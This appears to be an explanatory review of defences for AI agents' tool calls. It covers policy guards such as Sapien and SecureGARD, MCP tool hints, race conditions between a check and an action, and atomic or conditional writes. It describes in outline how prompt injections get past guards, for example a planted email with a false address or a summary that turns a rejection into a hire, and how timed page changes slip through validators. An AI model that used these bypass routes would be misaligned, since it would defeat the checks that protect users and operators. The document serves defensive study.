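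Sapien's memory lasts for one task. If a customer makes six separate requests, the agent works under six separate policies, and each can allow a refund of 90 dollars. To enforce a monthly limit per customer, the shop needs a ledger that persists across tasks and covers every agent and employee who can issue refunds. Running totals for each agent would miss a customer who spreads requests over several agents.

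### How much the policies ruled out

Tests of agent defences usually plant injections and count how often they succeed, so a good score may reflect the model's caution more than the guard's effectiveness. Tiffany and colleagues assumed instead that an attacker already controlled the agent completely and could fool every yes-or-no check. They then asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

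Across 949 pairs of tasks and attacks on AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out between 93.2% and 95.2% of the attacks, depending on the model. A plain list of tool names, also generated separately for each task, ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks across 32 applications, where the experimenters wrote attack goals that used the tools each task required. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks there, and the list ruled out 32.4%. A list of names can stop attacks that need a tool the task does not, but it can do little when the task and the attack use the same tools.

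Most of the attacks that got past Sapien, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon, depended on meaning. Usually the agent made a permitted call with harmful content, such as a summary of interview feedback that changed a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was similar. The other 16% on Toolathlon got through because the policy was looser than necessary. Often it specified which folder the agent could write to but not which file.

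Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien as without it. They finished one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, and their success rate on the full Toolathlon suite was within 4% of the unguarded rate. On Toolathlon, Sapien also did better than the list of names. A model that must allow or forbid a risky tool outright often forbids it, whereas Sapien can allow it under tight conditions. The main drawback was slower runs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds instead of 548, largely because writing a policy took about two and a half minutes.

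Some tasks were lost because a policy rested on a false assumption about the environment. One policy required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, but the database stored it as "London Luxury", so Sapien blocked a legitimate call. That mistake erred on the safe side, but another policy used the wrong name for a parameter, which left the real parameter with no condition.

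The security figures count attacker goals that experimenters specified, so they do not estimate how often a permitted call has an effect nobody anticipated. Tiffany and colleagues also explicitly assume that the tools behave as documented, which removes much of that problem from their analysis.

### Facts that no argument reveals

Suppose the agent issues a single refund of 90 dollars for order 8841, and the call satisfies both the owner's rule and the Sapien policy. It could still go wrong in several ways:

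- The buyer has since sold her shop account, and the refund goes to the account's balance, where the new holder can spend it.
- The tool takes an amount without a currency and pays in the shop's default currency. Somebody has changed that setting from US dollars to Kuwaiti dinars, so the customer receives nearly 300 dollars.
- An overnight job treats every refunded order as cancelled and deletes the files that the customer uploaded with it.

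In all of these cases, the call looks the same as the harmless one, so the two-line proof about mixed labels also applies. Command lists in coding agents have failed similarly, because surrounding settings changed what an approved command did.

The currency problem is the simplest to fix. The refund policy in Uchibeke's specification requires a currency field and rejects any currency that the operator has not listed. This puts the previously hidden currency in the call's arguments, where a rule can check it, provided the payment system uses that field instead of the default setting.

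Finding out that the account was sold requires a lookup, just as the volume ID at PocketOS meant little until somebody checked what used the volume. A Sapien policy can require the agent to read the account record before it issues the refund, though the record may change between the lookup and the payment. However, the model that writes the policy would first have to identify the problem from the request and the tool documentation alone. To account for the overnight job, it would need documentation that mentions the job. Uchibeke states explicitly that the specification does not defend against unintended side effects of authorised actions.

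### Declared effects and who vouches for them

A guard could reason about such facts if somebody declared what each action needs and what it changes. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds a guard on this idea. The guard translates calls to different tools into shared classes of action, so two email programs with different commands both yield a "send email" action, and one set of rules covers them. An action class can relate to a state of the world in four ways: it can require, establish, invalidate or observe that state.

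Before a call runs, SecureGARD checks whether the facts it has verified during the task cover every state the action requires. If they do, the action is ready. If something is missing, the action waits while the agent tries to obtain the evidence. SecureGARD forbids any action that exceeds what the user authorised. In one example, a user asks the agent to send a payroll file to Dora, and a planted email supplies a false address and claims that it has already been verified. Sending requires a verified recipient, and the email's claim does not count as verification. The agent looks Dora up in the contacts, the addresses conflict, and SecureGARD blocks the message. The shop's owner could write a similar rule that requires a verified account holder for a refund, and it would catch the sold account. McCarthy's qualification problem remains, because the owner has to think of each requirement.

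The declarations in SecureGARD come partly from Xiong and colleagues, who fixed a vocabulary and some starting rules, and partly from a language model, which proposed further rules from records of training tasks in AgentDojo. Each proposal needed support from several independent tasks, and a proposed effect also needed a verified difference between the states before and after the action. Accepted rules had to be logically consistent with the other rules and compatible with held-out tasks. The procedure added 24 rules, which Xiong and colleagues froze before testing.

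This is better support than a tool author's bare assertion, but it is evidence only about simulated tools. It also cannot reveal an effect the vocabulary has no term for. If the vocabulary covers payments and account balances but not customers' uploads, no number of training runs will produce the rule that a refund deletes files. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the relations also cannot yet express conditional effects. Lin's two-lock suitcase is an example of such an effect.

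SecureGARD also relies on its declarations while it runs. It records an observed fact only when the fact appears in a tool's structured reply, but after a successful call it also records any states the action is declared to establish. If a refund tool reports success when it has only queued the payment, and the payment later fails, SecureGARD's record may hold a false fact that later decisions use.

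No attack succeeded against SecureGARD in the main tests on three benchmarks. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 27.3% of runs with no defence and in 10.3% with Progent. When there was no attack, the agent completed 67.4% of tasks with no defence and 58.8% with SecureGARD. The completion rate dropped more on AgentDyn, a benchmark with changing environments, where it fell from 73.3% to 26.7% with Qwen3.8-Flash.

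The declared effects are only part of the reason no attack succeeded. SecureGARD also edits suspicious material out of tool results before the agent reads them, and it did so in 421 of 477 attacked AgentDojo runs. The agent proposed an action that served the attacker in 38 runs. SecureGARD rejected or delayed such actions in 13 of those runs, and at least one such action went ahead in 26, though none achieved the attacker's goal. When Xiong and colleagues switched off the reasoning about states, the attack success rate rose only to 0.21%, or about one run in 477.

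Most tools in everyday use carry a much simpler declaration from the tool's provider. The Model Context Protocol's read-only hint indicates whether a tool changes anything, and its destructive hint indicates whether a change removes something or only adds to what is there. If the provider leaves the hints blank, client programs should assume that the tool makes changes and that they may be destructive. Clients commonly use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation.

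The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification tells clients to consider such descriptions untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's official reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, is stricter and says clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from untrusted servers. In a blog post on the hints, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete the user's files anyway. The post adds that in practice most clients treat installing a server as enough reason to trust it.

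Even an honest, trusted provider can give a hint that is wrong, or one that is accurate but unhelpful. A refund adds an entry to a payment ledger and removes nothing, so the provider of `issue_refund` could truthfully mark it as non-destructive. The hint would also be the same for refunds of 5 dollars and 5,000. An interest group within the project is considering whether clients should evaluate some hints at run time instead. The Model Context Protocol post distinguishes hints from contracts. If a safety guarantee depends on a declaration being true, something other than the hint, such as network controls or a sandbox, has to enforce it.

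This makes Sapien's assumption about documentation look more demanding. Its policy-writing model is safe from planted instructions only if no attacker writes the tool descriptions, and in the Model Context Protocol each server supplies its own descriptions.

### Policies at one level, enforcement at another

The shop's owner wants nobody to receive more than 100 dollars from the shop without a person's approval, but the guard only enforces a condition on one parameter of one tool. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this mismatch a semantic gap and argues that the gap makes it hard to find the right place to enforce a policy on an agent.

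Conventional computers reduce the problem by dividing the work between layers. An operating system controls which programs may write to which files, but it doesn't represent a website's cookies, so the browser controls which site receives which cookie. Each rule is enforced in a layer that represents the things the rule mentions. An agent turns a broad request directly into low-level calls, with no layer in between that represents customers and refunds. According to the paper, the same agent may also work through shells, web services and graphical interfaces, and a policy holds only if every route to an operation passes through a check. In the shop, money could also leave as store credit, as a discount on the next order, or through a shell command that contacts the payment provider directly.

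SecureGARD's shared action classes partly restore the missing layer, since one rule about refunds can cover every tool correctly classified as making them. This classification still fails for a shell. Tiffany and colleagues also found such general-purpose tools difficult, because checking whether an arbitrary program matches the user's intent requires analysing the program. In their Toolathlon tests, they disabled a tool that runs Python code and required conditions on shell commands. They recommend giving agents narrow tools whose arguments make the effect clear.

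Even with narrow tools, someone has to establish that the formal rule matches the policy the owner intends. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes the criterion that the formal policy and the ordinary-language policy should give the same decision in every state the system can enter. The paper concedes that nobody can check this directly, because ordinary language is ambiguous and words such as "sensitive" and "harmful" depend on context. The owner's limit is unusually precise, but `amount ≤ 100` still fails the criterion in any state where the default currency is the Kuwaiti dinar.

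## State that changes between the check and the action

A guard can confirm that the buyer still owns the account behind order 8841 a moment before the refund goes out. If the account changes hands between the check and the refund, the shop pays a stranger, even though the guard checked the right condition and read an accurate record. Security researchers call this interval the time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap.

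### A file name that comes to mean another file

Studies of operating systems described such gaps as early as 1976. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, work through the classic Unix example. Some Unix programs run with the powers of root, the administrator account that can change any file, no matter who starts them. Suppose one of them has to save a log in a file that its user names. It should write there only if the user could have done so without help, and the usual code takes two steps:

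1. The program calls `access`, which reports whether the user may write to the file named `/tmp/X`.
2. If the user may, the program calls `open` on `/tmp/X` and writes the log.

The program runs as root, so `open` would succeed on any file, and only `access` provides protection. Between the two calls, another process can delete `/tmp/X` and create a link with the same name to the system's password file. The program then writes to the password file, which `access` never checked. Several versions of xterm, a terminal program, had this flaw. The mail program binmail had a similar one. It checked that a user's mailbox was an ordinary file and then added the letter as root, but the mailbox could be replaced with a link to another file between those steps.

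Bishop and Dilger say that such a flaw can be exploited only if two conditions hold. The program must leave an interval between two calls, the later of which relies on the earlier (the programming condition), and someone else must be able to invalidate the program's assumption during that interval (the environmental condition). Their tool searched source code for these intervals and reported 24 possible ones in the mail server sendmail. It did not check the environmental condition, which varies between machines, so a human analyst has to determine whether an untrusted user could alter any directory on the file's path. If not, the interval is harmless on that machine, though the same program may be exploitable on another.

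The classic remedies depend on how Unix refers to files. Each time a program makes a call using a file name, the kernel, the core of the operating system, looks up the name again. When a program opens a file, the kernel issues a number called a file descriptor, which stays attached to that file even if the name later points to a different one. If the program opens the file once and then uses only the descriptor, nobody can redirect it by swapping names.

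Early binding cannot fix the race in `access`, because that call accepts only a name. Dean and Hu (2004), in *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, date the call to 1979 and say it has had the race from the start. They describe repairs that combine the check and the use. The program can start a helper process that gives up root's powers, opens the file as the ordinary user and passes back the descriptor. Alternatively, the kernel could offer an option that makes `open` itself apply the user's permissions. Either way, the kernel checks permissions and opens the file in a single call, and because individual Unix calls are atomic, nothing can happen between the two steps.

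Dean and Hu also prove that if a program keeps checking names separately, no ordering of calls is safe against an attacker who wins every race. The attacker puts a permitted file in place before each check and the protected file before every other call. All the checks pass, and the program finds no inconsistency, because its other calls all reach the same protected file. The proof extends to any program that cannot check something and acquire it in one step, as is often the case for agents.

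Early binding also does not prevent changes to the object itself. Bishop and Dilger point out that the object can change during the interval, as well as the link between the name and the object. A descriptor guarantees that the program gets the same file, but the file may have new contents.

### Two tool calls with a model in between

When a Unix program makes a check on one line and acts on the next, the gap between them is usually a tiny fraction of a second, whereas an agent's gap lasts as long as its model takes to choose the next call. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers on the security of what agents execute and classed only two as studies of this gap. The survey traces the gap and several other weaknesses to one root cause: authorization is "checked once and trusted forever."

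*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025), the earlier of the two papers, introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark of 66 tasks drawn from AgentDojo's simulated tasks. It excludes prompt-injection tasks and tasks with fewer than two tool calls, since a gap needs at least two. Each task comes with a reference sequence of tool calls. The paper labels a task vulnerable if an early call in that sequence reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it being unchanged. By this standard, 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. The label means that a badly timed change could cause trouble, but it does not measure how often such changes happen or how much harm they do.

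Lilienthal and Hong tried three defences on a GPT-4o agent. In one, prompt rewriting, a model rewords the user's request before the agent plans, to discourage plans that check something and act on it later. The agent produced vulnerable plans for 55 of the 66 tasks without rewriting and 53 with it. The requests were so explicit that they left the planner little choice of tools, which Lilienthal and Hong think explains the small effect.

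State integrity monitoring is meant to detect the gap. Before the agent runs, GPT-4o reads the tool descriptions and judges whether each ordered pair of tools could form a vulnerable sequence. At run time, a program stops the agent when a flagged pair comes up. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference sequences and 14% in the plans the agent actually made. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.62 and 0.57. The monitor had less information than the human labellers, who saw the request and the whole plan, because it classified pairs of action labels using only the tool descriptions.

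The tool fuser joins a flagged pair into one tool, so the second call follows without a pause for the model to think. In the simulated Slack workspace, this cut the average interval between the calls from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. The fused tool, which Lilienthal and Hong call atomic, is atomic only from the agent's side, because nothing in their description stops another user from changing the workspace during the remaining 0.07 seconds. The model also cannot read the first result before the second call runs, so fusing suits pairs that need no decision from the model between calls.

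With all three defences combined, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The paper does not explain why the initial figure was only 12% when 55 of the 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable. Possibly the 12% counts only runs that the automatic monitor flagged. The monitor caught 14% of vulnerable plans, or about eight of the 55, and eight of 66 runs is 12%. If so, the improvement is about three fewer runs flagged by a monitor that misses most vulnerable plans. The shorter interval is the most reliable result because it comes from measuring time directly.

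### Pages that change while the agent plans

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent captures the page, waits, typically 5 to 15 seconds, while a model chooses an action, and then clicks or types on the page, which may have changed by then. In one of the paper's examples, an advertisement on the Forbes homepage loads late and covers part of the area the agent means to click, so the click opens the advertiser's site.

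They define the flaw precisely. Let *s*c be the state of the page when the agent captures it and *s*u the state when the action takes place. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that action *a* refers to in state *s*. The vulnerability occurs when

*s*c ≠ *s*u and Bind(*a*, *s*c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*u).

The action *a* is the same on both sides, so a guard that reads only the call and its arguments cannot detect the difference. The second half of the condition is also needed, because a state change may not affect what the action does. When a clock on the page ticks, the page is in a new state, but the "buy" button still refers to the same purchase.

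Their benchmark, DYNWEB, covers three types of change:

- **Interface changes** alter which elements exist or where they are. A subscription box appears over the link to an article, or a carousel moves from advertisement A to advertisement B.
- **Data changes** leave the layout alone and alter a value. The user allows a ticket purchase at up to 600 dollars, the agent reads a price of 500, and the price is 700 by the time it clicks.
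- **Expiring state** makes a step invalid after a time limit, as with a one-time password or a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

Jiang and colleagues built nine pages of this kind and added five cases on real sites, including the carousels on eBay and Amazon. They tested ten open-source agents, and seven failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use, passed only the five interface cases.

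Those three agents select page elements instead of screen positions. An agent that clicks at a position, say 140 pixels across and 247 down, hits whatever is there at that moment. An agent that selects a button holds a reference to the button itself, much as a Unix program holds a file descriptor. If the button moves, the click follows it, and if the button disappears, the click usually fails without hitting something else. How an agent clicks matters more than how it reads the page. The agent Midscene reads the page's structure but clicks by position, and it failed every interface case.

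Early binding doesn't help when a file's contents change after the check, and it doesn't help with the ticket either. The agent clicks the button it chose, but that button now buys a ticket for 700 dollars. Similarly, the agent types the code into the correct field, but the code has already expired.

The failure rates show that these races can happen, but they don't measure how often. The pages built for the tests change on fixed schedules so that the experimenters can test the gap reliably. In two of the real cases, the agent has to report the price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and it fails if the page shows a newer price by the time it answers. Those prices refresh every few seconds, so an agent that thinks for ten seconds has little chance of passing, even though the delay would harm few users.

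### Validate, then act

Jiang and colleagues' defence, which they call pre-execution validation, checks the page again just before each action:

1. When the agent captures the page, the software attaches two observers, functions built into the browser that report changes. One logs elements that appear or vanish, edited text, and changes to attributes that affect what an element does, such as a link's address or whether a button is disabled. The other logs changes in the size of visible elements.
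2. The observers keep logging while the model plans.
3. Immediately before the action, the software reads the log. If the log is empty, the action goes ahead.
4. If the log contains any change, the software drops the action and alerts the user.

The experimenters added this to a sample agent from OpenAI that had failed every case. They ran each of the 14 cases ten times and counted a case as a failure if any run went wrong. The failure rate fell from 100% to 0% for all three types of change. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates had no measurable effect. The observers added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle, which is negligible compared with the model's inference time.

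A gap remains because browsers have no general way to freeze a page while an outside program checks it and clicks. Jiang and colleagues measured about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the action. The observers also report changes with a slight delay, so a change just before the check can be missing from the log.

The scoring treats a dropped action as a success. On a page that is certain to change, software that dropped every action would also score 0%. In the one-time password case, the defence stops the agent from submitting a code that no longer works, but the user is still not logged in. Jiang and colleagues do not report how many tasks the protected agent completed, so the experiment shows that the defence prevents stale actions but not how much useful work the agent can still do.

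### What no failures in 140 runs can support

If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* runs succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least one time in twenty. For 140 runs, that rate is 2.1%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, approximates this upper 95% bound as 3/*n* when *n* is above 30.

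In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations without serious complications. They applied it to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb from a damaged blood vessel. Depending on their size, these series were compatible with a risk of anywhere from 0.4% to 12%.

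At best, then, the 0% result means the failure rate is below about 2%. Even at 2% per risky page, an agent that visited fifty such pages would have a 64% chance of failing at least once.

The 2% upper bound assumes that the 140 runs are independent, but ten runs of one agent on one page with one schedule are closer to ten copies of the same test. If the 14 cases are the independent units, the same formula gives an upper bound of 19%. Neither figure describes real use, because the bound applies only to the population from which the runs are randomly sampled, and Jiang and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate kinds of change. Nobody knows how those cases compare with the pages that agents usually visit.

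The paper's appendix has more informative evidence, from trials that deliberately aimed a page change at the 0.13-second gap. The experimenters estimated that the agent took 10 to 15 seconds to plan, so they scheduled the change within that range. A change fixed at 13 seconds got through in 2 of 1,000 trials, and a change at a random time in the range got through in 3 of 1,000. The failure rate under this kind of attack is therefore above zero, but the main experiment was too small to show it. If the true rate were 0.3%, about two-thirds of experiments with 140 runs would have no failures.

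The success rates observed in the experiments are roughly a tenth of what the timing figures in the appendix imply. If planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a five-second range, an attacker's best chance of hitting a 0.13-second gap is 0.13 divided by 5, or 2.6%, which is about 26 successes per 1,000 trials. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real planning times and gaps vary more than their model allows, but they do not explain the difference. The observed rates would fit an effective gap of 10 to 15 milliseconds. They would also fit planning times that often fell outside the estimated range, in which case an attacker with a better estimate would succeed more often.

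### Random changes and timed ones

Shortening the window helps a lot when changes arrive at random. If they come at an average rate of *r* per second, independently of what the agent is doing, the chance that at least one falls in a window of *w* seconds is 1 − e^(−*rw*). The table applies this formula to the measured windows, assuming one relevant change a minute.

| Window | Where it comes from | Chance of a change during one action | Chance of at least one in 50 actions |
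|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | Browser agent planning, no validation (Jiang and colleagues) | 15.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1.70 s | Two separate tool calls (Lilienthal and Hong) | 2.8% | 76% |
| 0.13 s | Browser agent with validation (Jiang and colleagues) | 0.22% | 10% |
| 0.07 s | Two fused tool calls (Lilienthal and Hong) | 0.12% | 6% |

Validation makes an undetected change about seventy times less likely for a single action. Over fifty actions, there is still a 10% chance of at least one undetected change, which may be acceptable for reading the news but too high for moving money.

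The formula stops working when the timing of a change depends on the timing of the action, which can happen without any malice. If a sale opens at noon, every buyer's agent acts in the same few seconds, just as the stock runs out. Two agents that respond to the same outage alert will try to repair the same server at once. The agent that overspent by booking a flight and a hotel in parallel made the conflicting change itself.

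An attacker can time a change deliberately, and the history of `access` shows how badly probability estimates can then fail. After proving that no certain fix existed without changing the kernel or switching user privileges, Dean and Hu proposed a probabilistic one. The program would check and open the file several times, confirming that it got the same file each time. With *k* extra rounds, an attacker has to win 2*k* + 1 races in a row. If the chance of winning each race is *p*, the chance of winning them all is about *p* raised to the power 2*k* + 1. In their experiments with realistic programs, *p* was at most around one in ten, so seven extra rounds would reduce the attacker's chance to around 10⁻¹⁵. They recognized that an attacker who synchronized with the program could make this estimate wrong, and suggested random delays to prevent that.

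A year later, Borisov, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a paper also titled *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, beat the seven-round defence in 92, 98 and 100 of 100 trials on three operating systems. Their attacker stayed synchronised with the program, which made each race easy to win. They also beat a randomised version. Dean and Hu had multiplied correctly, but their value of *p* came from attackers who could not tell when to act.

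Jiang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they argue that the 0.13-second gap is impractical to exploit. Planning time varies with hardware and network delays, they write, and the attacker cannot observe it. Their stress test supports this for an attacker who schedules a change in advance and hopes. It did not include one who reacts to the agent's behaviour. A safety argument that relies on the short window therefore needs a further statement about the environment:

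*Nobody who can change the page can tell when the agent has finished its last check.*

### Changes that never reach the monitor

The observers report changes to the page in the browser. Suppose an airline raises a fare from $500 to $700 in its own database while the agent's page still shows $500. Nothing in the browser has changed, so the log is empty and the validator allows the click. The validator succeeds in the DYNWEB version of this case because the new price appears on the page. Many real pages show a new price only when the user reloads them or reaches the checkout. Shrinking the window to zero would not help, because the log would still be empty.

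In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between a desktop agent's screenshot and its click on ten tasks. The delay averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Xu's defence takes a new screenshot just before the click and compares it with the old one, both around the target and across the whole screen. It also compares the lists of open windows. In 180 trials, an attacker put something visible on the screen during the delay, and the defence stopped the click every time. But in another 45 trials, the attacker changed what the click did by altering the web page, leaving every pixel the same. The defence raised only one alarm in those trials, which Xu attributes to an unrelated flicker in the browser.

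A monitor that reads the page's structure, like the one in DYNWEB, may detect a change that doesn't alter the pixels. It cannot detect another program's window moving over the browser, which Xu's screenshots show. Using both monitors would catch more changes, but neither would detect a change in the airline's database. If the airline provides a way to do so, the agent could request the fare from its server just before buying, but the fare could change again before the purchase went through.

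### What harmless changes cost

Most changes to a web page have nothing to do with the agent's task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and moving widgets can trigger their monitor and cause unnecessary pauses, but they don't report how often this happens. These pauses could be frequent. An advertisement that refreshes every 20 seconds will change during half of all ten-second planning periods, so the validator would drop half the actions planned on that page. Users who get an alert for each dropped action will soon stop reading the alerts.

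Xu reports no false alarms in 30 trials without an attacker. The true false-alarm rate could still be nearly one in ten, by the formula behind the rule of three. The trials also ran on a quiet test desktop.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, directly measured the problems that harmless changes cause for agents that manage computer infrastructure through a database. In one example, an agent has read that a data snapshot passed validation and is about to promote it to regular use. Before it does, the record could move from version 17 to version 18 either because an auditor adds a note or because the snapshot fails a new validation. Promotion is still safe after the note but unsafe after the failed validation.

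Zheng and colleagues paired harmless and harmful changes in this way for sixteen kinds of operation and compared guards that check different things at the moment of writing. The strictest guard blocks the write if anything in the system has changed. A version guard blocks it if the record the agent read has a new version number. A condition guard ignores version numbers and tests whether the facts that make the action safe still hold. None of the guards allowed an unsafe write when the declared conditions covered the danger. Among 1,600 harmless changes, however, the strictest guard blocked every write, the version guard blocked 80%, and the condition guard blocked none. DYNWEB's validator is closest to the strictest guard, since any logged change stops the action.

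The version guard could itself fail when it took the expected version number from the model, because models sometimes miscopy numbers. In 43.7% of its proposals, the small model Phi-4-mini wrote a different version number from the one it had been shown. If a harmful change happened to move the record to the number the model had written, the guard allowed the write. This led to unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions across the three small models in the main test. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding software recorded the version at the time of reading and supplied it to the guard, so the version number, like a file descriptor, was reliable when the system issued and kept it.

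The condition guard is the best of these, but it depends on someone having written down the right conditions. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards outside the declared conditions, and all five got past it. Any guard that tests particular facts faces McCarthy's qualification problem, the difficulty of listing every condition an action needs to succeed. A guard that stops at every change needs no such list, but it blocks more work because it treats every difference as a possible danger.

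The condition guard's results also depended on where the check took place. The database evaluated the conditions as part of the write. Zheng and colleagues compared this with the more familiar arrangement, in which an application reads the record, checks it, and then sends an unconditional write. When they forced a change between the application's check and its write, 45.5% of decisions ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check at all.

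## Joining the check to the action in one step

A bank account holds 500 dollars, and an agent tries to transfer 400 out of it. The guard reads the balance, which covers the transfer, and allows the call. Before the money moves, a card payment takes out 200. The transfer still runs because the guard has already allowed it, and the account ends up 100 dollars overdrawn.

A second check just before the transfer would shorten the interval but not remove it, just as the browser validator still left about 0.13 seconds before the click. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) offers a proof that no guard can close the gap while checking and acting remain separate steps.

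### Split and atomic systems

Fernandez divides actions into those of the agent, which need the guard's permission, and those of the environment, which don't. The card payment belongs to the environment. Three functions describe what happens to an agent's action *a* in state *s*:

- **Admissibility**, Adm(*s*, *a*), is true or false of the state and the action together. A transfer of 400 is admissible when the balance is 500 and inadmissible when it is 300.
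- **The decision function**, D(*s*, *a*), gives the guard's verdict, which is to allow the action, refuse it, or escalate it to a supervisor.
- **The transition function**, T(*s*, *a*), gives the next state, as before.

Fernandez assumes that D is always right about the state it reads, so D never allows an inadmissible action or refuses an admissible one, though it may escalate either. Any failure must then come from timing, not from a badly written rule.

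In a split system, D and T run as two steps. D reads state *s*, other parties may then change *s* into *s*\*, and T runs in *s*\*. An atomic system produces the verdict and the new state in one indivisible step. Both systems compute the same two things, but only the split one has an intermediate state in which another party can act.

Most permission software counts as split under this definition. Fernandez's examples include Open Policy Agent and Cedar, two programs that evaluate access rules and return a decision for other software to enforce. A guard that approves a tool call and then hands it to the tool has the same structure.

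### The proof and what it assumes

The proof needs four assumptions:

1. In some state *s*, action *a* is admissible and the guard allows it.
2. Some environment action *e* changes *s* into a state *s*\* in which *a* is inadmissible.
3. The guard cannot prevent, delay or reorder environment actions, and in a split system they can happen between the verdict and the execution.
4. The guard sees the state only as it is when D runs.

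The following run is then possible in any split system:

*s* → guard allows *a* → *e* happens, giving *s*\* → *a* runs, giving T(*s*\*, *a*)

The last step executes an inadmissible action. This run cannot occur in an atomic system. If the system acts before *e*, the state is *s* and the action is admissible. If it acts after *e*, D reads *s*\* and refuses or escalates, so T does not execute.

Fernandez's wording of the first two assumptions is slightly too weak, because it lets them concern different states and actions. Suppose an agent may always read a file but never write to it. Reading satisfies the first assumption, and writing satisfies the second as soon as any outside event occurs. Yet a split guard that allows every read and refuses every write is always correct, whatever happens between the check and the action. The proof works once both assumptions refer to the same *s* and *a*,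 as they do in the list above.

With that repair the theorem is correct, but most of it is already in the assumptions. The second assumption is that a harmful change is available, and the third is that it can happen at the worst moment. The proof then needs only three more steps. Dean and Hu's proof about Unix file names relied on a similarly well-timed attacker. The theorem is still useful because it rules out several repairs. The proof does not depend on how sophisticated D is, so a better policy language does not help. A live feed of outside data does not help either, since the data can change after the guard reads it, and repeating the check leaves another gap after it.

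Fernandez says the theorem does not cover every setting. If nothing else can act between the two steps, as in a purely sequential program, the bad run cannot occur. If a lock keeps everything else out from the check until the action finishes, the system counts as atomic. If interference occurs at random, a split system fails with some probability, which may be low enough to accept.

The guard only has to exclude the environment actions that would matter, so there are more possible repairs than the two Fernandez allows in closing: keeping environment actions out of the interval, or joining the check to the action. For example, a bank can place a hold on the 400 dollars, checking the balance and setting the money aside in one step. Other payments can still use the remaining 100 but not the held money, so the transfer can safely run an hour later. The hold must be atomic, but it is a small operation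 inside the bank's own records. Some facts need no protection because nobody can undo them. If a refund depends on an order having arrived yesterday, that will still be true when the refund goes out.

An operator can therefore ask, for each of the guard's conditions, who could make it false before the action runs. Only conditions that somebody could change need a lock, a hold or an atomic step.

### An approval can go stale too

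Escalation passes the decision to a person. In Fernandez's model, the system records the request and the state *s* in which the agent made it, then waits for the supervisor's answer. An approved action runs in whatever state holds at that time. Fernandez proves that escalation keeps the guarantee if and only if the system checks admissibility again at that point and runs the action in the same step. Otherwise, the original argument applies to the supervisor's verdict too. The interval is also much longer, because a person may take an hour over a request that a model planned in ten seconds.

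A person's judgment can't be part of an indivisible step, because it ends before the click reaches the server. But software can treat the approval as one more condition. It records the concrete action the person approved and the facts that justified the approval, then checks those facts again as part of the action.

Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, built a prototype along these lines. In their main example, an agent proposes a refund of 80 pounds under a limit of 100 and waits for approval. The refund is still justified if the customer's display name changes during the wait or the limit falls to 90, but not if the limit falls to 50 or another worker has already paid it. The prototype stores the conditions behind each pending action and retests the ones that a change affects.

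Retesting is still a separate step from payment, so Lyu and colleagues also send version numbers to the system that pays the refund, which rejects the refund if they are out of date. In one test, they lowered the refund limit after the final retest but before the payment. When the payment system compared only the order's version, it made all 100 invalid refunds, because the limit was in a different record. When it also compared the policy's version, it rejected all 100. These were repetitions of one scripted sequence, so they demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how often limits change between retest and payment.

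An action can also change after approval. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Intent to Execution Grant* that an approval may cover an earlier version of what the agent finally submits. Their design issues a single-use grant for the exact final action and rechecks the conditions when the agent redeems it. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to redeem the same grant succeeded. The test used a small in-memory store, but it covers the practical danger of one approval letting an action run twice.

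### Writes with a condition attached

Databases have long offered ways to join a check to a write. The simplest is the version guard that Zheng and colleagues tested, which the database can apply within the write itself. For an account that stood at version 7 when the guard read it, the command is:

```
UPDATE accounts
SET balance = balance - 400, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 'A' AND version = 7;
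```

With this command, the transfer from the start of the section goes differently:

| Event | Ordinary write | Conditional write |
|---|---|---|
| Guard reads the account | Balance 500 | Balance 500, version 7 |
| Guard checks that 500 covers 400 | Allows the transfer | Allows the transfer |
| Card payment takes 200 | Balance 300 | Balance 300, version 8 |
| Transfer reaches the database | Balance −100 | Database finds no version 7 and changes nothing |

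The program then reads the account again, finds 300 dollars, and has to refuse the transfer.

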